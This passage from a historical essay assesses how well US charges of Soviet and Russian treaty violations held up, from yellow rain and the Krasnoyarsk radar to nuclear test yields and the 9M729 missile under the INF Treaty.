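Moscow could have knocked the radar down as a goodwill gesture and still said it was for satellites, and a year earlier Karpov had asked the Americans not to "rub its nose in it". Pressure therefore does not explain why Shevardnadze made the admission at home, but the rest of his speech does. In excerpts from his *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1989), he presents honesty as part of a new foreign policy and condemns the sending of troops to Afghanistan, which he and Gorbachev had learned about from the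 radio and the newspapers. The Soviet leadership had approved the radar and the invasion within a few months of each other in 1979. Admitting to both did the new leaders little harm and set them apart from the men who had made the decisions.

The Soviets then dismantled the radar, and the gap in radar coverage stayed open for more than two decades. After the ABM Treaty ended in 2002, Russia was free to build an early-warning radar inland, and it put one near Yeniseysk. *Plugging the Air Defense 'Gorbachev Gap'* (2017), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that the new radar was running in test mode and would close the gap that Gorbachev had left.

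## How well did the other Cold War findings hold up?

Shevardnadze's speech settled the charge over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Moscow made no comparable admission about most of the other charges in Reagan's January 1984 report. Outsiders have had to judge those charges from laboratory results, seismograms, defectors' accounts and data the Soviets handed over under later treaties.

Two of the seven matters in the fact sheet contain two charges each, which makes nine charges in total. For example, one sentence in the Reagan Library's text includes the charges that Moscow kept an offensive biological weapons programme and that it helped its allies use toxins in war. The first charge was true, but nobody has ever confirmed the second.

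| Charge | Grade in January 1984 | Evidence the public had seen | Status now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive biological weapons programme | "repeatedly violated" | None in the fact sheet | True; Russia's president and several defectors confirmed it |
| Toxins used in Laos, Kampuchea and Afghanistan | "repeatedly violated" | Refugee testimony, yellow samples, laboratory results | Unconfirmed; the yellow samples were bee faeces |
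| Inadequate notice of the exercise Zapad-81 | "violated" | The notice itself, which other governments had received | Sound |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | "almost certainly" a violation | One sentence on siting, orientation and capability | True; Moscow admitted it in 1989 |
| Encoding of missile-test signals | "a violation" | None | The encoding was real; the rule was vague |
| SS-X-25 as a second new missile type | "probable violation" | None | Soviet data from 1991 support it |
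| SS-X-25 warhead too light, if the missile was an old type | violation | A mention of one test | Moot if the missile was new |
| SS-16 missiles deployed at Plesetsk | "probable violation" | None | Russian histories support it |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | "likely violation" | None in the fact sheet | Probably wrong |

The first long outside critique, the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), appeared within two months. John Pike and Jonathan Rich examined five of the seven matters, leaving out the toxins and the military exercise, and concluded that few, if any, of the alleged violations could be proven. That fairly described the public evidence but turned out to be a poor guide to what the Soviets had done.

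### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The poisons were trichothecenes, which certain moulds produce. The US government said the Soviet Union had supplied them to Laos and Vietnam, whose forces had used them against resistance fighters in Cambodia and against the Hmong, a highland people in Laos whom the CIA had armed during the Vietnam War.

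Two State Department reports in 1982 listed about 400 alleged attacks. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Perry Robinson 2008) describes the main kinds of evidence. Refugees and soldiers said they had seen aircraft spray a yellow substance that fell like rain, and some said it had killed hundreds of people. They handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then reported trichothecenes in some of the samples and in the blood and urine of alleged victims. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was the best-known critic of the charge, so his account is not neutral, but it relies heavily on declassified government telegrams.

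The toxin theory was only two months old when Haig announced it. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker 2001) dates it to July 1981, when Sharon Watson, a toxicologist at the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, noticed that the refugees' symptoms, which fitted no known chemical weapon, resembled trichothecene poisoning.

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, examined a yellow sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, and all were mostly pollen. American officials replied that the enemy had added the pollen on purpose. Watson, who called it a "very clever, clever mixture", told reporters that once the spray had dried, people would kick up the dust and breathe the toxins deep into their lungs.

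The spots did not turn into dust easily, though. More importantly, Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A factory in the Soviet Union was very unlikely to have produced such mixtures. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them.

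Meselson and a colleague described the spots to Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and Seeley said they were bee faeces. Nobody knew whether Asian honeybees defecated together in large enough numbers to look like spray from an aircraft, so in March 1984 Meselson and Seeley went to Thailand with a Thai bee expert to find out. A press report, *Scientists call "yellow rain" claim a lot of old bee faeces*, describes a five-minute shower that left about 200 spots per square metre on the scientists and their Land Rover. The bees flew too high to see easily, which helps to explain why villagers had not blamed them. In 1976, some Chinese villagers had also taken yellow showers for poison from aircraft, until scientists from Nanjing University identified bee faeces.

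Bees explain the yellow spots but not the trichothecenes, which other laboratories could not find. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found none. Porton Down found none in about 50 more, or in 20 samples of blood and urine, and Swedish and French defence laboratories also found none. The Minnesota laboratory had reported its highest reading, 143 parts per million, in yellow material from an alleged attack in Laos. The Army and Porton Down detected no toxin in their portions of the same sample, though both could have detected as little as a few parts per million.

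Meselson and Perry Robinson think the Minnesota results were probably false positives. The laboratory had worked for years with large amounts of the same toxins, and a trace left on glassware could have contaminated a sample. In a 1986 letter to Scientific American, Seeley, Nowicke, Meselson and the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin complained that the work had met none of the usual standards for forensic chemistry: independent confirmation, full disclosure of the control samples and proof that nobody had tampered with the evidence.

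Defenders of the charge answered that the toxins had broken down before the other laboratories tested for them. Tucker reports that a Navy researcher had found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. But the Minnesota laboratory received its most toxic sample seven months after the alleged attack. If the toxins decay that quickly, the original positive result is also hard to explain. The blood tests have a similar problem. In Army experiments on monkeys, a breakdown product of the main toxin was a useful sign of poisoning for only the first six hours, while refugees usually gave blood weeks after the alleged attacks.

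The refugees' testimony also weakened when the US government checked it properly. Early interviewers had let Hmong interpreters choose people who said they had witnessed attacks, and had then asked leading questions. From late 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense departments re-interviewed witnesses and looked for others who had been in the same place. One man who had claimed to have seen attacks "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about them from others. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia mountain, where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, said he had never experienced one.

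In November 1985 the team cabled Washington that the information on the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government did not publish the cable, and Meselson's group learned of it only through the Freedom of Information Act. The secrecy does not seem to have protected any source or method.

Allied governments were not much of a check on the American charge either. Tucker records that Britain, France and Canada publicly supported it, while Australia was openly sceptical. Douglas Hurd, a British Foreign Office minister, gave it his government's full support in December 1982, eleven months after a British government scientist had found the pollen.

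The best later defence of the Yellow Rain accusation comes from Katz and Singer, who reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents for *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (2007). They point out that bees cannot account for landmines, poisoned water or the 69 alleged attacks in Afghanistan. They say that more than 60 per cent of refugee reports between 1979 and 1982 matched intelligence about battles and flights. They also scored each type of evidence for its reliability and its fit with rival explanations. On average, deliberate attacks scored 7.64, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3.

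The authors acknowledge that these scores are their own judgements, and Katz was a consultant to the State Department's biological weapons office. The match with battles is also weaker evidence than it looks. Aircraft were firing rockets and dropping smoke markers, and probably tear gas, on frightened people who were often already ill, so reports of poison would coincide with military flights whether or not the aircraft carried poison.

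Katz and Singer conclude that someone used lethal chemical or toxin weapons, but that nobody can now identify the agent or where it came from. Even their conclusion supports only part of the 1984 finding, which had named both the agent and its source. No investigator ever recovered a chemical munition from Laos or Cambodia, and the government has since destroyed its samples.

Officials had said at the time that they held compelling secret evidence. That evidence included a secret intelligence estimate of February 1982, which described the evidence of the Soviet role as "thoroughly convincing", though not scientific proof. Robert Gates conceded in 1991 that the CIA's allegation about chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been false. As of 2001, the US government had not withdrawn the charge about Southeast Asia, and Watson and two other analysts who had worked on it still believed it.

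The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying a particular family of toxins, and almost none of the evidence for that has held up. Nobody can rule out that a few harassing agents, or even an unknown poison, were used somewhere in those wars.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The charge about nuclear tests depended on a formula. An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest, called P waves, travel through the body of the Earth to stations thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists convert the strength of the recorded wave into a magnitude, *m*, and then estimate the yield in kilotons, *Y*, from this equation:

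*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

The logarithm is to base 10. The constant *b* sets how quickly magnitude rises with yield, and *a* depends largely on the rock under the test site. Seismologists find both constants by fitting the line to explosions whose yields they know. The United States had declassified enough of its yields for them to do this in Nevada (Evernden and Marsh 1987), but they had no such data for the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

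Volcanoes were active in Nevada fairly recently, and the rock there absorbs more of a P wave than rock in most other places. The ground under Semipalatinsk is older and more stable and lets more of the wave through, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. Anyone who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would overestimate the bomb's size.

The seismologist John Murphy published widely used constants for both sites. For Nevada, *a* is 3.92 and *b* is 0.81. For Semipalatinsk, *a* is 4.45 and *b* is 0.75. Suppose that a Soviet explosion registers a magnitude of 6.0. The Nevada formula gives

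log *Y* = (6.0 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.57, so *Y* is about 370 kilotons.

The Semipalatinsk formula gives

log *Y* = (6.0 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.07, so *Y* is about 117 kilotons.

The first result is more than twice the legal limit, and the second is well within it. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude makes a large difference to the result.

American officials corrected for this problem, but the size of the correction was disputed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government introduced a correction of 20 per cent in 1977–78 and later raised it to 30, while many seismologists wanted about 40. These figures were probably hundredths of a magnitude unit, since changing a yield by 20 per cent would hardly have mattered in a dispute this large. If so, the corrections meant subtracting 0.2, 0.3 or about 0.4 from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada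 formula.

| Method for a Soviet explosion of magnitude 6.0 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 370 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, 0.2 subtracted | 209 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, 0.3 subtracted | 158 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, 0.4 subtracted | 119 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk formula | 117 kilotons |

The government's later correction puts this explosion slightly over the legal limit. The correction that many outside seismologists preferred puts it within the limit, and gives almost the same result as the formula for the site itself.

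The administration took much of its case from a study by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The study used the correction of 30 and found nine Soviet tests above the limit since 1976, two of them between 200 and 250 kilotons and one just over 300. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden recalculated the yields using corrected P waves and surface waves, which depend less on the local geology, and found no test above the limit. The head of the verification programme at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory said there was "no hard evidence" of violations.

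Critics of Moscow also pointed to a Pentagon chart that showed the largest Soviet explosions in Kazakhstan roughly doubling in size between 1978 and 1979, just after the Americans changed their formula. They argued that the Soviets might have learned of the change and taken advantage of it. Sykes and Evernden drew up a fuller chart, which showed the yields rising in steps over three years. The Soviets had moved their big tests from the Arctic to a site near a city, and the two seismologists thought the Soviets might have been checking how much the ground shook before they went up to the limit. A chart cannot prove either explanation, but the second does not require the Soviets to have known about the new formula.

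Later work put the seven largest Soviet explosions of 1976 to 1982 at almost the same size, close to the limit of 150 kilotons. One would expect this if the designers were using their full allowance. With explosions this close to the limit, random error would push some estimates over it even if the formula for estimating yield were perfect.

To supply the missing data, the treaty's protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests from each distinct area for calibration, but only once both had ratified. Reagan would not submit the treaty to the Senate without stronger verification, because his officials feared that the Soviets would supply false figures. The Federation thought ratification should come first, since it would bring the data that could settle his doubts. Both positions were reasonable. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (Office of Technology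 Assessment, 1988) points out that nobody can call a treaty verifiable without first deciding how much risk to accept.

The two governments measured each other's explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The Americans fired a device in Nevada on 17 August, with Soviet scientists present, and the Soviets fired one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with Americans present. Each side lowered a cable into the ground near the device. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing gave the yield, so they didn't need to know how seismic P waves travel under Kazakhstan.

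Both governments had planned explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons. American technicians were at the test site for the Soviet explosion, which had a magnitude of about 6.0. A later seismic study estimated its yield at 112 kilotons, but the uncorrected Nevada formula would have put it at about 370 kilotons, which would have been a violation. In 1989 Soviet scientists also published the yields of dozens of older tests at Semipalatinsk, which gave seismologists more data for relating magnitude to yield.

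A new protocol with on-site measurement allowed the treaty to enter into force in December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so the Americans never measured a Soviet test under the new rules. The administration had repeated the "likely violation" charge in its later reports, but the charge seems to have lapsed without being confirmed or formally withdrawn. The Federation was right about this charge, and the government was probably wrong.

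### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. American intelligence suspected that the anthrax had escaped from the city's military microbiology centre, which would suggest that Moscow was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Washington publicly raised the question in March 1980.

The Soviet government falsely blamed the outbreak on meat from infected animals. The story was believable because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and people do catch it from meat. Soviet officials later added details about contaminated animal feed and illegal meat sales, and in 1988 a group of Soviet doctors presented the story to audiences in the United States. Several Western scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible.

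Satellite evidence could not settle the matter. *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021) notes that experts knew remote technology was inadequate for finding biological weapons, and that the Cold War rivals could not agree on inspections. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters. The useful evidence came from the victims' bodies, because anthrax from meat attacks the gut while inhaled anthrax attacks the chest.

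Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, kept tissue and notes from the autopsies when the KGB confiscated the hospital records. In 1993 they and an American colleague reported that 42 of the dead had inhaled the anthrax. Meselson went to the city in 1992 with a team that included Guillemin, and in 1994 the team reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military centre. Animals had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979.

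By then Russia had already admitted that the military caused the outbreak. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when it happened, said so in May 1992. That September, in a joint statement with Britain and the United States, his government acknowledged the illegal programme and promised to end it.

Defectors revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, went to the United States in 1992. He had been deputy director of Biopreparat, a pharmaceutical organisation that served as a cover for much of the work. Tucker describes the defectors' accounts as mutually reinforcing, and they describe a far larger effort than the few words in the 1984 fact sheet suggested.

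The charge about the programme was therefore right, and the scientists who believed the tainted-meat story were wrong, but this does not show that they were wrong about yellow rain. Alibek doubted that the Soviets could have made large amounts of trichothecenes without his knowing, though he admitted he did not know about every part of the programme. Meselson and Perry Robinson, who call the Soviet programme massive and illegal, say there is no evidence that it included these toxins.

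The administration put both charges in one sentence, which made it easy for people to accept or reject them together. A reader who had followed the story of the bees had some reason to distrust the other charge as well, even though it was true.

### Missiles, coded signals and an exercise

Pike and Rich most strongly criticized the charge about the SS-16, an intercontinental missile carried on a truck, which the Soviets had promised in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy. The Americans suspected that some were ready for use at Plesetsk, a test centre in northern Russia. The Federation of American Scientists called the evidence "meager" and cited the administration's own earlier statements. Richard Perle had said in 1982 that the claim of deployment went beyond the available evidence, and in March 1983 the Pentagon told a senator in writing that it did not believe mobile SS-16s were operational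 there. Ten months later the government called them a probable violation, without explaining what had changed.

According to Russian histories of the missile published since the Cold War, about forty launchers were on combat duty at Plesetsk from 1976 until the mid-1980s. If they are correct, the charge was true, and the Federation was wrong to say that the Soviets seemed to be keeping the agreement. Its criticism of the evidence was still fair. The public record does not show whether the administration had new intelligence by 1984 or simply guessed correctly.

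The dispute over the SS-X-25 was similar. Moscow had already named another missile as its one new type under SALT II, and said the SS-X-25 was only an improved SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The treaty counted a missile as new if it differed from an older one by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the load it can deliver). The Americans had poor data on the SS-13 because they had watched its tests with less capable equipment, and Moscow said they had miscalculated its throw-weight.

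The Federation concluded that without proof of a 5 per cent difference there was no violation. In its 1991 data for START, Moscow declared a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the new missile, by then called the SS-25, a difference of 67 per cent. START and SALT II did not measure throw-weight in exactly the same way, but only a very large difference in definition could account for that gap.

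If the missile was new, the separate charge about its warhead doesn't matter, because the warhead rule applied only to old types. The American case for that charge was weak anyway. The Soviets had implied they were flying a lighter instrument package in place of the warhead, and the Federation noted that four or five tests were too few to rule this out.

SALT II's rule on coded signals was vague. It banned encoding the signals from missile tests only "whenever such denial impedes verification", and it did not say which of a test's 40 to 60 channels mattered. Nobody disputed that the Soviets were encoding a lot of the data, and reported levels ranged from 30 to 98 per cent. Moscow said this did not impede verification and offered to discuss any channels that Washington needed, but Washington replied that the Soviets already knew which ones those were.

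The Americans were reluctant to be specific because a list of the channels they needed would have shown the Soviets how they analysed the tests. The Federation answered that naming channels the Soviets had already blocked would reveal little. That argument is persuasive, at least for channels the Soviets had encoded completely. The Federation still judged the American complaint probably justified, and recommended a ban on encoding. START largely banned encoding in 1991, and the two sides also agreed to exchange recordings of the data.

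The charge about the Soviet exercise Zapad-81 was the easiest to check. Under the Helsinki Final Act, governments had to announce exercises of more than 25,000 ground troops in advance and give certain details. The Soviet notice left out basic information such as the number of troops. Every government that received it could see the omission, so the United States had no secret to protect. In 1986 the Helsinki states agreed on stricter rules for notices and allowed inspections on the ground.

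The Federation's worst mistake was about the radar. It argued that the site was so unsuitable for early warning that the radar must be for aiming anti-satellite weapons. It considered the suggestion that the Soviets had chosen the site to be near a railway and avoid building on Arctic permafrost, but dismissed it because the Soviets had plenty of experience building in the Arctic. That suggestion was close to the truth. Pike and Rich had assumed that a government would not break a major treaty to make a construction project easier.

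They did better at judging how much the violations mattered. They said the disputed tests would have given Moscow no military advantage, and that a single-warhead mobile missile like the SS-X-25 was a kind of weapon many American strategists wanted both sides to adopt. Losing the treaties would have been worse than any of the five violations they examined. Little that has emerged since contradicts this. The biological programme was much more serious, but it was not among the charges they reviewed.

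### Did the stated confidence mean anything?

The charges that the administration stated flatly held up no better than the ones it hedged, which suggests that its grades were unreliable. Leaving aside the conditional charge about the SS-X-25's warhead, it stated four charges flatly and hedged four. Of the flat charges, the biological programme and the exercise were real violations, the toxin charge has almost no support left, and the charge about coded signals depends on how one reads the treaty. Of the hedged charges, the radar was a violation, the SS-X-25 and the SS-16 very probably were, and the nuclear tests probably were not.

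Of the charges that can be settled, two of the three unhedged ones were right, as were three of the four hedged ones. These numbers are far too small to show that hedging made a charge more reliable, and a different verdict on yellow rain alone would put the unhedged charges ahead. All the charges also came from one administration in one month and concerned one adversary. At most, the results suggest that a reader in 1984 would have gained little by trusting the unhedged charges more.

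The two charges that held up worst both had less independent evidence behind them than they appeared to. One involved some 400 reported attacks, but a single laboratory had produced nearly all the positive toxin results. The other involved nine large explosions, but the same formula had produced all nine yield estimates. If the laboratory's glassware was dirty or the formula's constant was wrong, each new sample or seismogram would repeat the error and make the case look stronger.

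## How did Washington reach and disclose its finding on the 9M729 missile?

The American case against Russia's 9M729 missile also depended on a single inference. American intelligence had watched Russia fire a cruise missile a long way from one kind of launcher and a short way from another, and had concluded that both tests used the same type of missile. That would have broken the INF Treaty, but testing two different types might have been legal. The United States announced its finding in July 2014 but did not explain this reasoning to the public until 30 November 2018, six weeks after President Trump said he would leave the treaty.

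### The ban and its exception

A cruise missile flies like a small pilotless aircraft, using aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Articles I and VI of the INF Treaty, in the text published by the Reagan Library, barred both sides from possessing, producing or flight-testing ground-launched cruise missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft remained legal.

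Article VII(4) defined range differently for new ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile's range was the distance of its longest test, while a cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. A cruise missile that could fly 2,000 km was therefore illegal even if it had never flown more than 400 km. This rule closed a loophole but made violations harder to prove. As the Congressional Research Service explains, cruise missiles can turn in flight, and the distance they cover depends on their altitude and path. One observed flight is unlikely to reveal the maximum range, so analysts also need estimates of the missile's weight and fuel.

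Article VII(11) of the treaty also allowed naval missiles to be tested from land, which is cheaper than firing them from a ship and makes the data easier to collect. Under this exception, a cruise missile did not count as ground-launched if it was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode" and took off from a fixed launcher at a test site. The launcher had to be used only for tests and look different from the launchers of ground-launched missiles.

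Satellites can be used to check most of those conditions but not to determine a missile's purpose, just as they could not determine the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar. A 1,000 km flight from a fixed launcher would therefore have looked the same whether the missile was meant for a frigate or for the army.

### Were the two missiles the same?

According to the U.S. State Department, the Russian design bureau Novator began developing the 9M729 in secret, probably by the mid-2000s. The developers first fired the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher at Kapustin Yar, a missile test site in western Russia. They later fired it there from a mobile launcher, always to less than 500 km. By 2015 they had finished a full series of tests from both launchers.

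Each set of flights could have been legal tests of another missile Novator was working on. The long flights could have been tests of the Kalibr, a naval cruise missile that could legally fly much further than 500 km. The short ones could have been tests of the 9M728 (also called the R-500), a ground-launched army missile with a declared range below the limit. Coats thought Russia had counted on this parallel work as cover.

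If the same missile made both sets of flights, neither set has an innocent explanation. The long flights show that the missile had a banned range, and the mobile launches show that Russia meant to use it on land. Article VII(11) therefore doesn't excuse the long flights, because its exception never covered missiles intended for use on land. It doesn't matter that the missile never flew more than 500 km from the mobile launcher, because the treaty's limit applied to the range a cruise missile was capable of.

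The United States has never published its evidence that the missiles were the same. Photographs would probably not be enough to prove it. Writing on Arms Control Wonk (2015), the analyst Jeffrey Lewis argued that the 9M729 and the navy's 3M14 were probably identical on the outside and belonged to a single family. Missiles in one family can share a body and an engine but carry different amounts of fuel, so one could have a range below 500 km and another above it. To prove the violation, an analyst would have to show that the missile on the truck had the same range as the one on the test stand.

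Intercepted telemetry could show this, because two flights of the same design should produce similar signals. The Diplomat suggested that American analysts would have needed such telemetry. More direct evidence could come from an intercepted phone call in which an engineer says that both tests used the same type of missile, or from a test plan handed over by an informant.

The State Department says it gave Moscow Russia's internal designator for the mobile launcher's chassis. Satellite images wouldn't show a designator that exists only in paperwork and conversation, so at least some of the intelligence probably came from documents, communications or people. This doesn't prove that the same source identified the missile, but it makes the American claim more believable than it would be if the United States had only images.

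Podvig heard that early in the dispute the Americans had described two tests to Russia, one from a permitted fixed launcher and another, a few days later, from a mobile one. The short interval fits the American explanation that both tests used the same missile, but a busy test range can also fire two different missiles in a week.

The State Department also offered public evidence of motive. Russia's defence minister, Sergey Ivanov, told his American counterpart in October 2004 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty, and in 2007 he suggested that both countries withdraw, but Washington declined. Russia then proposed extending the ban to every country, which also came to nothing. Moscow clearly disliked the treaty, but it could have left with six months' notice. Coats said Russia stayed because it wanted to keep the United States bound while it quietly built its own missiles. That would be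 a good reason to cheat, but it does not prove that the two missiles were the same.

### From the first tests to the public finding

American intelligence saw Russia begin testing a new cruise missile in 2008. Nobody outside the government could have known this, and the executive branch published no annual compliance report between 2005 and July 2010.

Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, said at a congressional hearing in December 2015 that the first tests had not looked suspicious and that evidence of a violation emerged only in 2011 (House Armed Services Committee, 2016). Until then, she said, the missile could have been a legal one for ships or aircraft. Mike Rogers, who chaired the hearing, read out a recent Denver Post interview in which she appeared to say that Russia had been testing a ground-launched missile since 2008. She replied that the newspaper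 had got it wrong.

In February 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service, two senators asked whether the administration had delayed telling Congress to keep the issue from interfering with the Senate's 2010 debate on New START. Rogers later asked whether the Senate had received any of the data during its New START hearings, and Gottemoeller repeated that officials had not yet known the missile was ground-launched. The INF Treaty's text supports her answer, because long flights from a fixed launcher would have looked legal until the same missile appeared on a truck. But the administration also had a strong political reason to give that answer. The public record does not establish whether anyone in the government suspected a violation earlier. Podvig guessed that somebody in the intelligence agencies had, but that the suspicion never reached senior officials.

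Late in 2011 the administration began telling members of Congress about its concerns. The members were the first people outside the executive branch who could question the analysts, though only behind closed doors. By December 2015, Gottemoeller had counted about 60 briefings, hearings and meetings with Congress on the missile, more than on any other issue in her experience. Jim Cooper, the senior Democrat on Rogers's subcommittee, asked his colleagues to keep the public part of the hearing short so they could go upstairs for the secret part.

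American officials first raised the matter with Russia in May 2013. Only the Russian government could check the charge without American evidence, because it had the missile. NATO allies heard about the charge in January 2014.

The State Department published the finding that July in its compliance report. It said that Russia was violating its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 km. Apart from the accusation, this wording repeats the treaty's description of what it bans, and the report added almost nothing else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted that the government had identified neither the weapon nor the date of the violation. Based on press reports, it suggested that the missile might belong to the Iskander-K system, which American officials later ruled out.

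### Four years of hints

After the finding, officials began to rule out specific missiles. Gottemoeller said publicly in December 2014 that the missile was not the Iskander. About a year later, Kristensen reported that two senior officials had privately also ruled out the R-500, the RS-26 ballistic missile and any naval or air-launched missile that Russia had fired from the ground. These denials narrowed the possibilities, but outsiders could not check them either.

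The June 2015 compliance report repeated the charge (Reif 2015, *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*) and cited two more paragraphs of the treaty, both about launchers. Under those paragraphs, if a launcher had fired a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for that missile.

Podvig compared the wording of the 2014 and 2015 reports and thought the change supported his earlier suspicion that Russia had tested a naval missile from a wheeled launcher, when the treaty required a fixed one. That would have been a technical violation of little military importance. Gottemoeller rejected this theory at the December hearing, saying that the violation was not "a technicality, a one-off event, or a case of mistaken identity". By then Podvig doubted parts of the theory himself, but he did not fully accept her denial. He had been right to focus on the two kinds of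 launcher, but he could not determine from the treaty and a few official hints whether Russia meant to deploy the missile on land.

One official statement from this period was easy to misread. The Congressional Research Service quotes administration officials as saying that the missile "has been flight-tested as a ground-launched cruise-missile system" to banned ranges. According to the later American account, all the long flights came from the fixed launcher, but most readers would have pictured a truck firing the missile far beyond 500 km. The statement is still defensible because the treaty's definition of a launcher for ground-launched cruise missiles includes fixed ones. A long flight from the test stand therefore counted as a test of a ground-launched system if the missile was for use on land. But only a reader who knew about the exception in Article VII(11) could have seen what the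 officials were leaving out.

In April 2017 the State Department described the information it had given Moscow. Arms Control Today's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017) notes that the department had previously given no details of these exchanges. The department now said it had given Russia the designator of the launcher's chassis, the names of companies and the coordinates of tests, but it did not make the designator, names or coordinates public. Outsiders could still use the description to work out which questions to ask Moscow.

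On November 29, 2017, Christopher Ford of the National Security Council staff identified the missile as the 9M729 in a speech, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* (2017). Analysts could then look for photographs, contracts and army units connected with that missile. Russia also had to answer for a specific weapon, and it soon acknowledged that the missile existed but said it was legal. In December the United States publicly named two of the companies involved when it placed export restrictions on the design bureaus Novator and Titan.

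Coats finally described the two kinds of test on 30 November 2018. His description let outsiders compare the American reasoning with the treaty, and the reasoning was sound. They still could not check the fact it depended on, because Coats only asserted that both kinds of test used the "same missile".

The longest public account came too late to affect the dispute. It appeared in the State Department's 2019 compliance report, which described the test pad at Kapustin Yar, Ivanov's approaches and the meetings with Russia. The department issued a shorter version in April and released the full report on 22 August (Bugos 2019, *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*), after the treaty had ended on 2 August.

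### What Moscow received and what the public received

The State Department's list of what it gave Russia is specific enough to compare with what it told everyone else.

| Subject | What Washington says it gave Moscow | What the public had by the end of August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Russia's internal designator for the chassis | The fact that Moscow had received the designator |
| Companies | The names of those developing and producing the missile and launcher | Novator and Titan |
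| Tests | A test history, with coordinates | The test range, the approximate years and the two kinds of launcher |
| Range | Between 500 and 5,500 km | The same, plus "well over" 500 km for the long flights |
| Name of the missile | 9M729 | 9M729, officially from November 2017 |
| Missiles ruled out | The R-500 and the RS-26 | The same |

The list does not mention test dates, but a test history without them would be strange, and Podvig's information about two tests a few days apart suggests that Russia received at least some. The missile's name first appeared on the list in the 2018 edition, after Ford's speech, so Washington may not have told Moscow the name much earlier than it told the public.

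Gottemoeller said that Russia had more than enough information to search its own records and find the programme. The Russian foreign ministry said it had received only "odd bits and pieces of signals". Outsiders have not seen the papers and cannot tell how detailed they were. But if the Americans did hand over coordinates and a chassis designator, Russian officials could almost certainly have worked out which missile was at issue.

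### Did the explanation need to stay secret?

When Coats's statement appeared, Podvig could find nothing in it that the government could not have released in 2014. The theory of the two launchers had been circulating since then, and people who knew the case had more or less confirmed it to him. Officials had answered outside questions by saying, in effect, that the questioners had not seen the intelligence. Podvig thought this attitude had helped bring the treaty close to collapse, and that an earlier explanation would probably have made the problem easier to deal with.

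The best argument for secrecy is that small details can expose sources and methods. If only a few dozen people ever used a chassis designator, publishing it could help Russian counterintelligence find the source. A test date can do the same if the launch looked ordinary from above and only the test team knew which missile was in the canister. The Diplomat said this was probably why the Obama administration had not told the story.

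This argument works for designators and dates, but Coats's explanation of the two launchers contained no dates, coordinates or chassis designator. His claim that the missiles were the same revealed that American intelligence could distinguish them from similar ones. But if Podvig's information is right, Moscow had known this since the Americans described the two tests to it, so hiding it from the public could not protect a source from Russia. Publication might still have taught China or Iran something about American methods, but not much if the account was as general as Coats's.

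The missile's name is a harder case, since the United States may have kept it from Moscow too. It had a good reason at first, because the name might have helped the Russians find the leak. But by late 2015, Kristensen and Lewis were publicly discussing the 9M729 as the likely missile. Officially naming the missile then would still have confirmed that their guess matched the secret intelligence, but it would have revealed much less than in 2013.

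Withholding the name also tested Russia's honesty. A cooperative government could identify the missile from Washington's description and explain it, while one that denied having any such missile would lose credibility when the name came out. Coats treated it as evidence of bad faith that Russia acknowledged the new missile only after the United States had publicised its designator.

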